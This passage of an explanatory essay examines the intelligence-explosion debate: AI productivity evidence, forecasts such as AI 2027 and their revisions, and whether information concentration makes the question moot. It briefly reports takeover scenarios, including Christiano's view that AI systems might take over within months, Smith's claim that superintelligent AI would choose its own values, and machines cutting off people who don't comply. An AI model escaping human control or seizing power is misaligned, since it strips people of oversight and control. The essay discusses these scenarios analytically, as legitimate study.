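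Software shows what happens when AI speeds up one stage of production more than the others. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. For developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work on their own, they estimated these combined effects:

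| Measure | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. This fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort needed at the next stage, which means that more code does very little to make up for a shortage of people to review it.

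Users may have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of newly launched apps hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study mostly leaves out software that companies write for internal use, so it could miss benefits there.

National statistics show little sign of acceleration. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, and at that rate output per hour would take 33 years to double. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.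 On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three.

Such figures leave out some benefits. The same paper cites evidence that chatbots are worth much more to their users than AI companies earn from them, and output statistics largely miss this gain. Large improvements in one occupation also barely show in a national average. If AI raised output by 30 percent in work that made up 2 percent of the economy, total output would rise by only 0.6 percent.

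The productivity figures are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They are weaker evidence against MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect a century's worth of progress to begin only after AI research effort has caught up with human research effort. People who expect slow change will find the rise in the Remote Labor Index harder to dismiss, though Narayanan could reply that completing a well-described project is only part of a job.

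### Why effects can come late and then quickly

Slow growth in productivity today doesn't guarantee slow growth in five years. Before electricity, a factory's steam engine drove all its machines through a system of shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced only the engine with electric power, which brought little benefit. The large gains came when they powered machines wherever they were needed and rearranged the factory around the production line. They also had to hire, train and manage workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing the economic historian Paul David, put the delay at nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened in 1882. Productivity in American factories then grew unusually fast in the 1920s.

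Computing followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, to about 3 percent a year, and stayed high for about a decade.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the pattern. Suppose firms produce 50 percent more once they reorganise around a new technology, and such firms start as 1 percent of the economy and double their share every two years. In the first two years, their growing share raises national output by only half a percent. Between the eighth and tenth years, their share goes from 16 to 32 percent, which raises output by about 7 percent.

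Bottlenecks produce a similar delay within a single job. If AI takes over another tenth of the original job each year and does its part instantly, output per worker rises by 11 percent in the first year and takes five years to double. Output doubles in the ninth year alone, when the human part shrinks from 20 to 10 percent of the original job.

But the historical surges were fast only by ordinary economic standards. An extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, as in the computing boom, leaves output per hour about 16 percent higher after a decade than it would otherwise have been, far short of a singularity.

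The delay may also be shorter for AI than it was for electricity, because AI could help with the reorganisation itself, which electric motors couldn't. AI that could do the work of engineers and managers could plan a company's reorganisation and write the software to carry it out. It could also help people start new companies that had no old methods to replace. This would reduce any delay caused by a shortage of skilled people, but a trial to see whether a drug harms patients after five years would still take at least five years.

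Faster AI research would not remove political resistance either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Where the forecasts differ

The two sides agree that AI will keep improving and that its effects will vary greatly between fields. They disagree most about what would happen after a company automated AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI would then take on a growing share of research in other subjects, starting with those that need few physical experiments. Investment in automated laboratories and robots would follow, and industrial growth would eventually speed up. Narayanan expects no sudden loss of jobs even after AI research is automated. He and Kapoor predict that people's work will move towards specifying what AI should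 do and supervising it, and that the economy will take decades to adapt.

They also disagree about how far AI can outdo people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason in principle why AI couldn't surpass the best people even at work that depends on insight and creativity.

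Slow economic change could still be unpredictable. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that some of the harmful effects of chatbots on their users surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections hadn't materialised. So if a singularity is defined by unpredictability, slow productivity growth isn't enough to rule one out.

Software may provide the earliest test, because companies adopted AI there first. Narayanan argues that coding was only about a third of a software engineer's work before AI, and that AI isn't reducing the effort of deciding what to build or of taking responsibility for the result. If he is right, the number of releases will continue to lag far behind the amount of code, even as models improve. If AI can take over the remaining two thirds, both releases and people's use of the new software should start to catch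 up within the next few years.

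## When people expect it

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced the best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion, predicted that AI would probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. That January, one of its leading members had expected AI to match top human experts only at the end of 2030, and another only in 2035. Such forecasts have moved by years within months, in both directions, and people often compare dates for different events. These forecasts are a reason to take a near-term explosion seriously, but not to place much confidence in any particular year.

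### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and AI still can't make the most important contributions to AI research on its own. Vinge's prediction remains open, with about four years left in the window.

Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to come in 2045, which is too far away to count as near-term. His singularity is a much larger event than Vinge's. He thought the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005.

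Kurzweil, Moravec and the AI researcher Shane Legg all estimated how much computing the human brain does and when computers would match it. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls the method's track record surprisingly good. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, which was too early, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg both chose the late 2020s, which looks much more plausible now than it did then. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated the compute needed to train a brain-like system, and her median date for AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution was 2050.

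### How *AI 2027* arrived at its dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. As *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes it, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. These dates are based on two calculations.

A "superhuman coder" is an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when one would arrive partly by extrapolating METR's time horizon, here the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. This was 15 minutes in early 2025, and they assumed that it was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years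 on METR's kind of task. At about 2,000 working hours a year, reaching that horizon would take 16 doublings, or six years, which gives a date of 2031.

But Lifland gave a 45 percent chance to a faster pattern, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The same 16 doublings would then take about three years. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 45 months, so the horizon would become infinite at the end of 2028. The full simulation also accounted for cost, speed, unreleased models, and AI's help with research, but the choice between these two patterns alone moves the date by three years.

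For the second calculation, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assumed that the superhuman coder would exist by March 2027. They estimated how long people would need for each later step without AI's help or more training compute, and how many times faster software progress would be with AI.

| Milestone | Speed of research with AI | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
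|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher, which can do the best researcher's whole job | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than any person at AI research | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence, much better than the best people at every cognitive task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

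In the step that would take people 19 years, for example, AI makes research 25 times as fast at the start and 250 times as fast at the end. If the speed rises smoothly in between, the step takes three to four months. The central estimates for all three steps add up to 118 years of human research, which the forecast fits into 13 months.

Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that these estimates rely heavily on intuition. Their 80 percent range for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human research. Their 80 percent range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

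The assumed starting date was also earlier than most of the forecasters expected. Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033. The reasons *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* gives for a later date include the difficulty of choosing an approach, dividing the work among a team of agents and combining the results.

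The scenario used 2027 because it was one of the most likely single years, which is different from the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to 2027, 15 percent to 2028, and spreads the rest over the following decades. The forecaster's most likely year is 2027, but their median is in the 2030s.

### How the dates have moved since

In 2018, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of AGI, by which he means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, was roughly 2070. By late 2020 it had fallen to 2030, and according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, it stayed between 2027 and 2030 for the next five years. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

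Both then moved later, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's forecast had slipped by about three years. The group objected that such articles compared its old most likely year with a new model's central result. Wiblin (2026) recalls a similar swing across the field, in which expected timelines shortened after the first reasoning models and lengthened again in the second half of 2025.

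*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes more of the change to corrections to the model than to new evidence about AI. In one version, a programming error made the superhuman coder arrive about nine months too early. The original model also left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. Jones had rejected that kind of assumption for the whole economy thirty years earlier. The original model left out experimental compute too, and adding it moved the date by about a year.

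In 2026 new evidence led forecasters to move their dates back towards the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that a company would value more than its entire human software staff. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Time horizons had grown faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

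By August the group had added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three gave him nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all of them, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concedes that the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

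The largest revision came on 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution to this speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%.

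This forecast depends heavily on METR's report, which covered one company and did not rule out a much smaller speed-up. The forecasters also published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

### Forecasts of different events

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that often appear together: that AI research will be automated, that superintelligence will arrive, and that the world will rapidly transform. A person can expect automated AI research soon without expecting the other two soon after. In December 2025, for instance, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60 percent chance within three years.

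Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long argued that AI's takeoff would be gradual. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) still described him in March 2025 as thinking a slow ramp-up more likely than runaway self-improvement. In November 2026, he gave what *AI #196*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, calls the Hinton lectures, and Patel interviewed him. By then he expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. His earlier view is compatible with this, since a gradual takeoff can still start early. But a takeover is different from the automation of research, and depends on what AI systems try to do as well as what they can do.

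Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the AI Futures Project's revision but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He also thought a complete loss of human control that year was realistic but unlikely.

Naam, who considers the self-improvement loop far too weak to cause an imminent explosion, also disputes the data behind many forecasts of short timelines. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from November 2026, he compares these forecasts with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on time horizons, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks. It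 is less of a problem for the November revision, which relied mainly on evidence from Anthropic. Naam had little data from Anthropic because it hadn't published comparable figures.

Surveys of AI researchers give much later dates, but the largest is already old. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The 69-year gap is hard to defend, since machines that were better at every task could presumably do every job. Answers also changed greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely an event was by a given year or when it would reach a given probability. Most respondents had probably not thought about the question for long.

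The same survey included a question about an intelligence explosion, in which AI-driven research makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that 53 percent of respondents considered this at least as likely as not. The question was about what would happen once AI did most research and development, so the answers don't show when respondents expect an explosion.

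| Forecast | Event | Expected date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6–12 months |
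| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median of 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | Median of 2116 |
| Narayanan, July 2026 | Reorganisation of the economy around AI | Decades |

Narayanan could be right about the economy even if Lifland and colleagues are right about AI research. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments are about the speed and scale of change and leave its direction largely undisputed.

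### How accurate forecasters have been

Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, admitted in 2022 that he and others had badly underestimated progress on two major benchmarks. He had previously predicted later dates partly because he thought people who work on AI safety are biased towards early ones.

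Even people close to the measurements underestimate AI capabilities. On 14 January 2026, a researcher now at METR published predictions for the year. The following month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the researcher wrote that the predictions about software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

These errors are a good reason to expect the next benchmark to fall sooner than most forecasters think. They are weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because AI can do well on a test without research becoming self-sustaining. No one has a track record of predicting intelligence explosions, since none has happened.

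Early forecasts have failed too, including Moravec's date of 2010. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's statement from March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. AI's results in mathematics are arguably that good, but for the prediction to come true, AI would have to reach that level in most of the other subjects within months.

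Kokotajlo has one of the better forecasting records. In 2021 he described how AI might develop up to 2026, and *Introducing AI 2027* judges most of it correct, though a member of his own project wrote that assessment. His errors included expecting AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did, and predicting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. In August 2026 his group estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and public interest in AI had risen much less than predicted.

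### How much the date depends on the assumptions

The group's simplest model from August 2026 shows how quickly small differences add up. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at leading companies twice as fast, and that full automation would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The model assumes that the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. This gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings. The results for several starting points and doubling times are:

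| Coding speed in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 3.6 months | Late 2027 |
| 2 times normal | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 2 times normal | 8 months | Mid-2029 |
| 1.2 times normal | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 1.2 times normal | 8 months | Around the end of 2030 |

The 3.6-month figure comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate their gains. The speed of 1.2 is the upper end of an earlier METR study's results, which METR thought were too low. The eight-month doubling time is only an illustration. All five dates are near-term, but they span about three years. The model doesn't yet include the steps from automated coding to superintelligence.

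Forecasts based on time horizons are even more sensitive. A critique on the Longterm Wiki found that changing one number in the AI Futures Project's earlier model, which controls whether horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa built a simpler model with eight inputs, which predicted that AI would automate 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032. METR published this result in February 2026.

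The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible. A pause, a new law or a shortage of investment could make the actual dates later without showing the model was wrong.

Better measurements could narrow the range. Kokotajlo would prefer to extend a trend in how much AI speeds up coding, measured in high-quality trials every six months, but no such series exists. He also worried that METR might largely stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are much more expensive to create and to test on people.

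## Whether concentrated information makes the question moot

Control of data, models and knowledge can give a few organisations great power without a singularity, so some writers treat debating one as a distraction. That conclusion follows only if power would end up in the same hands with or without an intelligence explosion. In December 2026 the best freely downloadable models were about three months behind the best closed ones. That gap is modest while AI improves steadily, but it would matter much more if self-improvement made progress very fast.

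### A family of views

Information concentration is the gathering of data, knowledge and the means to interpret them by a few people or organizations. The weakest claim about it is that it is dangerous whatever happens to AI. A stronger claim is that it is more dangerous than runaway AI self-improvement. The strongest is that whoever controls information already has the power that matters, so a singularity would change little. Only the last claim would make the question moot, and it is unclear where it was first stated.

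Some early related arguments date from the 1990s and 2010s. In a 1998 contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, the writer David Brin argued that science, justice, democracy and free markets all depend on the accountability that open flows of information make possible. But he also thought a singularity very likely, and cared what kind it would be. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier was more dismissive. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he criticised digital networks for concentrating money and power. A year later, in *The Myth Of AI*, he compared AI to a god for whom people build pyramids while an elite benefits. His example was the translators whose work trains translation software and enriches whoever runs the computers.

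Soon after the release of GPT-4, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed argued in *AI doomers are wrong. The 'existential threat' is about who controls information* that superintelligence was a fantasy and that the real threat was the use of AI to manipulate what people know and believe. Derek Levine, a writer on US-China relations, compared the two dangers most explicitly in a 2026 commentary for Asia Times. He called the focus on recursive self-improvement misplaced and thought a more immediate risk was that a few companies and states would control information while personalised AI gave each user a slightly different version of reality.

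Both writers rely partly on low expectations of AI. Ahmed thought the technology behind chatbots was already peaking and couldn't produce fundamentally new knowledge. Levine doubted that AI could make major conceptual breakthroughs, which he thought depended on lived experience. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 contradict Ahmed and at least weaken Levine's case. Their warnings about information can hold without these premises, since a company that can read everyone's messages is powerful even if its models never build better models. But without the premises, neither writer has shown that an explosion can safely be ignored.

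The historian Yuval Noah Harari doesn't rely on such premises. In a chapter of *Nexus* reproduced in Zen Book Club's *The Silicon Curtain*, he argues that computers make it easier to gather information and power in one hub. A few digital empires might then dominate the world, or it might split into rival networks whose users could hardly understand one another. Harari asks readers to imagine that someone in Beijing or San Francisco has the entire personal history of every politician, journalist, colonel and chief executive in their own country, including every illness and bribe. That country might be a "data colony" even if no foreign soldier had entered it. It might also be poorer, because it would export raw data and import finished AI products, much as Egypt once sold cotton to Britain and bought back expensive textiles.

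Harari also gives a reason to doubt the boldest claim, pointing out that gathering the world's information is of little use to anyone who can't process it, and that in 2000 no AI could process so much. If the power of data depends on the quality of the AI interpreting it, a sudden improvement in AI would make the same data far more powerful.

*Three AI Futures*, an essay in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes an "automation singularity", in which people would lose power to machines that aren't superintelligent. Automated customer service already allows few exceptions, some employers constantly monitor workers against productivity targets, and some governments use AI to score their citizens. The essay predicts that organisations will give AI systems control over ever larger networks, and that these systems could cut off people who don't comply. This is plausible for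 a government that runs a single system for everyone. It is less convincing for businesses, since thousands of companies provide poor service through bad chatbots without gaining much control over anyone.

### Why authority follows information

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Seth Benzell give a more exact mechanism in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* (2018). They start from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that much of the knowledge an economy needs is local, such as what one shop's customers like, and that no central planner could collect it all. A human brain couldn't process it all either. The heads of large organisations therefore had to delegate, which limited their power. Digital networks can now move local knowledge to the centre, and AI can process it there.

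Their example is a wholesaler who sells through a local retailer. The wholesaler puts effort W into the product, the retailer puts effort R into understanding customers, and the shop's revenue is √(W × R). The cost to each is half the square of their effort. At first both have essential information, so they split the revenue equally. Each bears the full cost of working harder but gets only half of the extra revenue, so both choose an effort of 1/4.

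Suppose sensors and sales data then give the wholesaler all the retailer's information. The wholesaler no longer has to bargain. It can specify how much work the retailer must do and pay just enough to cover the cost of that work. Since all the extra revenue now goes to the wholesaler, it profits from raising both efforts to 1/2.

| | Both have essential information | Wholesaler has all of it |
|---|---|---|
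| Effort by each | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Revenue | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total cost of effort | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Total surplus | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| Retailer's pay | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Retailer's surplus | 3/32 | 0 |
| Wholesaler's surplus | 3/32 | 1/4 |

(The paper's text puts the total surplus under bargaining at 1/8, but 3/16 is correct and agrees with its own table.)

Total surplus rises by a third, so efficiency improves. But the retailer now works twice as hard for the same pay and gains nothing from the business. The wholesaler could give back the 3/32 the retailer lost and still keep 5/32, more than before, though the new arrangement doesn't require it to.

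The retailer loses out only because it has one possible partner, with information that no rival has. If two wholesalers had equally good data and competed for the retailer, they would bid up its pay, in the simplest case until it received the whole surplus.

Brynjolfsson and Benzell illustrate the danger with Wal-Mart, which used information systems to track sales and deliveries. In its first full year, the Wal-Mart in Independence, Iowa, sold $10 million of goods, but the town's total retail sales rose by only $2.1 million. The store therefore seems to have taken most of its sales from other shops, and a dozen local businesses closed over the next four years.

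### What AI adds to the mechanism

Brynjolfsson later worked out a more general model with the economist Zoë Hitzig in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025). The model has a headquarters and several local managers, for instance in a chain of cafés. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, it is more efficient for the manager to own the café as well, because an owner has something to fall back on if negotiations with headquarters fail, and so has more reason to learn what customers want. If AI can record and transfer that knowledge, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and can coordinate all the cafés.

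AI could also let headquarters handle more cafés at once. In the model, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

where N is the number of cafés and K is how many of them headquarters can process. The coordination gain, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort adds when headquarters directs the cafés together. The manager's autonomy, α, is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could get without headquarters.

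With ten cafés and an autonomy of 0.2, if headquarters can process information from only five cafés, coordination must make effort about 2.5 times as productive to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters process information from all ten, about 1.24 times is enough. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds, for example if headquarters' own investments matter much more than the managers'.

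Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops this way in the 1980s. Software at headquarters prescribed when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the decline of independent shops, whose share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to about a third between 1977 and 2007. But by a similar measure that Brynjolfsson and Benzell quote, small family firms had 70 percent of retail sales in 1948. Much of the decline therefore probably happened before shops had computers, so it isn't clean evidence about information technology.

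In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that AI could just as well move knowledge outwards. He points out that headquarters also has hard-to-copy knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. If AI gives that knowledge to a restaurant owner, the owner may no longer need the franchise. AI could also let one person do the work of a department. Goldfarb thinks this depends on many people having access to AI, and that competing models, including open ones, would limit developers' power.

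Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some decisions would stay local. AI still handles rare cases badly, a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, and people may want a human judge even if a machine would be more consistent. But they expect much more centralisation overall if AI surpasses people at all cognitive work.

They use their model to choose between ownership arrangements by efficiency, so it has little direct bearing on political power. They suggest that economic power could become political power through lobbying, control of the media and weaker trade unions. People might also invest less in education if their knowledge no longer gave them bargaining power. These links are plausible, but the model doesn't establish them.

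### Smith's argument that the debate matters little

In November 2026 Noah Smith argued on Noahpinion that debating an intelligence explosion isn't very useful, though his reasons don't concern who holds information. His first reason is that if an explosion is possible, it will happen. He argued that halving the pace of AI progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, but only a complete halt would prevent it. Smith thinks frightened governments could slow AI down but couldn't stop it. He also doubts that safety research could keep up with an explosion, and thinks the superintelligent AI would end up choosing its own values.

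Smith's other reason is that steady progress would have much the same result. He points out that nobody counts AI's rapid improvement in mathematics since 2023 as an intelligence explosion. At the current rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

Smith concedes that a delay of two or five years "isn't nothing", though he jokes that people would spend it trying new restaurants. Its value depends on how governments and companies use it. If an inspection system for AI laboratories took three years to set up, starting in late 2026, it would be ready before an explosion in 2030 but not before one in 2028. A few years could also be enough to find out whether a safety method that works on today's models still works on stronger ones.

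Speed may also be dangerous even if safety research and governments keep up. Ord adds that if each new model were a much bigger advance than the last, people would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. He lists several measures between a general slowdown and a complete halt, including a limit on how much ability may rise each month, compulsory pauses at set levels, and bans on particular forms of self-improvement. Smith's doubts about enforcement apply to these measures too, but because they target the loop itself, they could do more than delay an explosion that would then run at full speed.

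Smith's first argument is also a problem for the claim about information. If a superintelligent AI chose its own values, the company that owned the data centres might have no more control than anyone else. The boldest version of the claim depends on people staying in charge of the AI, which an intelligence explosion would put in doubt.

### How far behind the followers are

A few companies already know much more about AI than everyone else. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report, so the public can't check how close the company is to automating its research. Its staff were also using stronger models than the public could buy. Companies with many customers may also have an advantage in data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed labs could dominate at least one technical area, possibly by training their models directly on user feedback.

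But open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to download and run, haven't lagged far behind the best closed models. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka measures the lag by checking when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the best open model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had come out in the 29 days between. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release.

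Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for January to May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a September estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models. The gap doesn't seem to be closing steadily. Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that open models would reach the frontier that day. Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date.

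These figures probably understate the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but by 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Open models may therefore do better on familiar tests than on new work. All of these comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, an open model that is three months behind the public frontier is six months behind the company's internal model.

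Running a downloaded model can also require a lot of hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading closed model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. None of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of its training data. Anyone with enough chips can therefore run the models, but the developers keep most of the knowledge needed to build their successors.

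Access depends on a few companies' willingness to keep publishing their models. An analysis by the research firm RedMonk, described in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, found that almost all of the largest and most capable open models were Chinese. Developers were waiting longer between announcing a model and releasing its parameters, increasingly for commercial reasons. Meta had moved from open models to a closed one, and Moonshot had tightened its licence. In July 2026 the White House hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models.

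Even so, control of information doesn't seem to have settled who wins the market. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, the Chinese share of business use rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026, measured by the amount of text processed. Revenue was much more concentrated, with closed providers taking 96 percent of the revenue from models on the service between May and September 2025.

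### Why a fast leader could pull away

The same lag in months can correspond to very different gaps in ability. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that the difference in benchmark scores between open and closed models had fallen almost to zero by February 2025. Yet only two months earlier, the lag in time had reached its widest point, nearly ten months, as measured in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Part of the change came from DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in between. But a follower can also be many months behind and almost as good if the leader has hardly improved in that time, or weeks behind and much worse if the leader is improving very fast.

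Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. Forethought's rough estimate was that full automation of AI research might cut the doubling time of efficiency from six months to one or two. If the follower makes the same progress as the leader but later, the leader's advantage in efficiency is:

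| Doubling time of efficiency | With a three-month lead | With a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

In the bottom row, a leader six months ahead of a rival with the same number of chips could do 64 times as much AI work. This is the strongest reply to the claim that concentrated information makes the question moot, because the same head start gives much more power when progress is fast. In the wholesaler example, a second wholesaler with equal data protects the retailer, but a competitor that can do only a small fraction of the leader's AI work gives much less protection.

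The advantage might not last. If the leader's progress levels off, a follower three months behind reaches the same level three months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those months to gain something rivals couldn't copy, such as control of chip supplies or a decisive military technology. It is hard to say whether a few months would be enough, partly because factories and armies change more slowly than software.

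Followers can also learn from leaders by studying published methods and training on the answers of released models. A leader that expected an explosion might keep its best models to itself, which would make this learning harder and lengthen the lag just as each month became more valuable. But the need for chips or experiments might limit the leader so much that a rival could keep up, and in that case there might be no explosion.

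Rapid change could also take power away from the people who hold it now. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) gives the example of Europe's landed aristocrats, who controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost their relative position. A company with the world's best collection of personal data could similarly lose out to one whose AI needed far less data. An intelligence explosion could therefore strengthen today's holders of information, replace them, or leave no human in control, and these outcomes differ too much for the question to be moot.

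The boldest claim, that concentrated information makes the question moot, is more plausible if there is no intelligence explosion. If AI improves steadily and followers stay a few months behind the leader, lasting advantages are more likely to come from customers, data and the right to set rules. But dismissing the debate on these grounds assumes that there will be no explosion, which is one of the positions being debated.

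### Which decisions depend on an explosion

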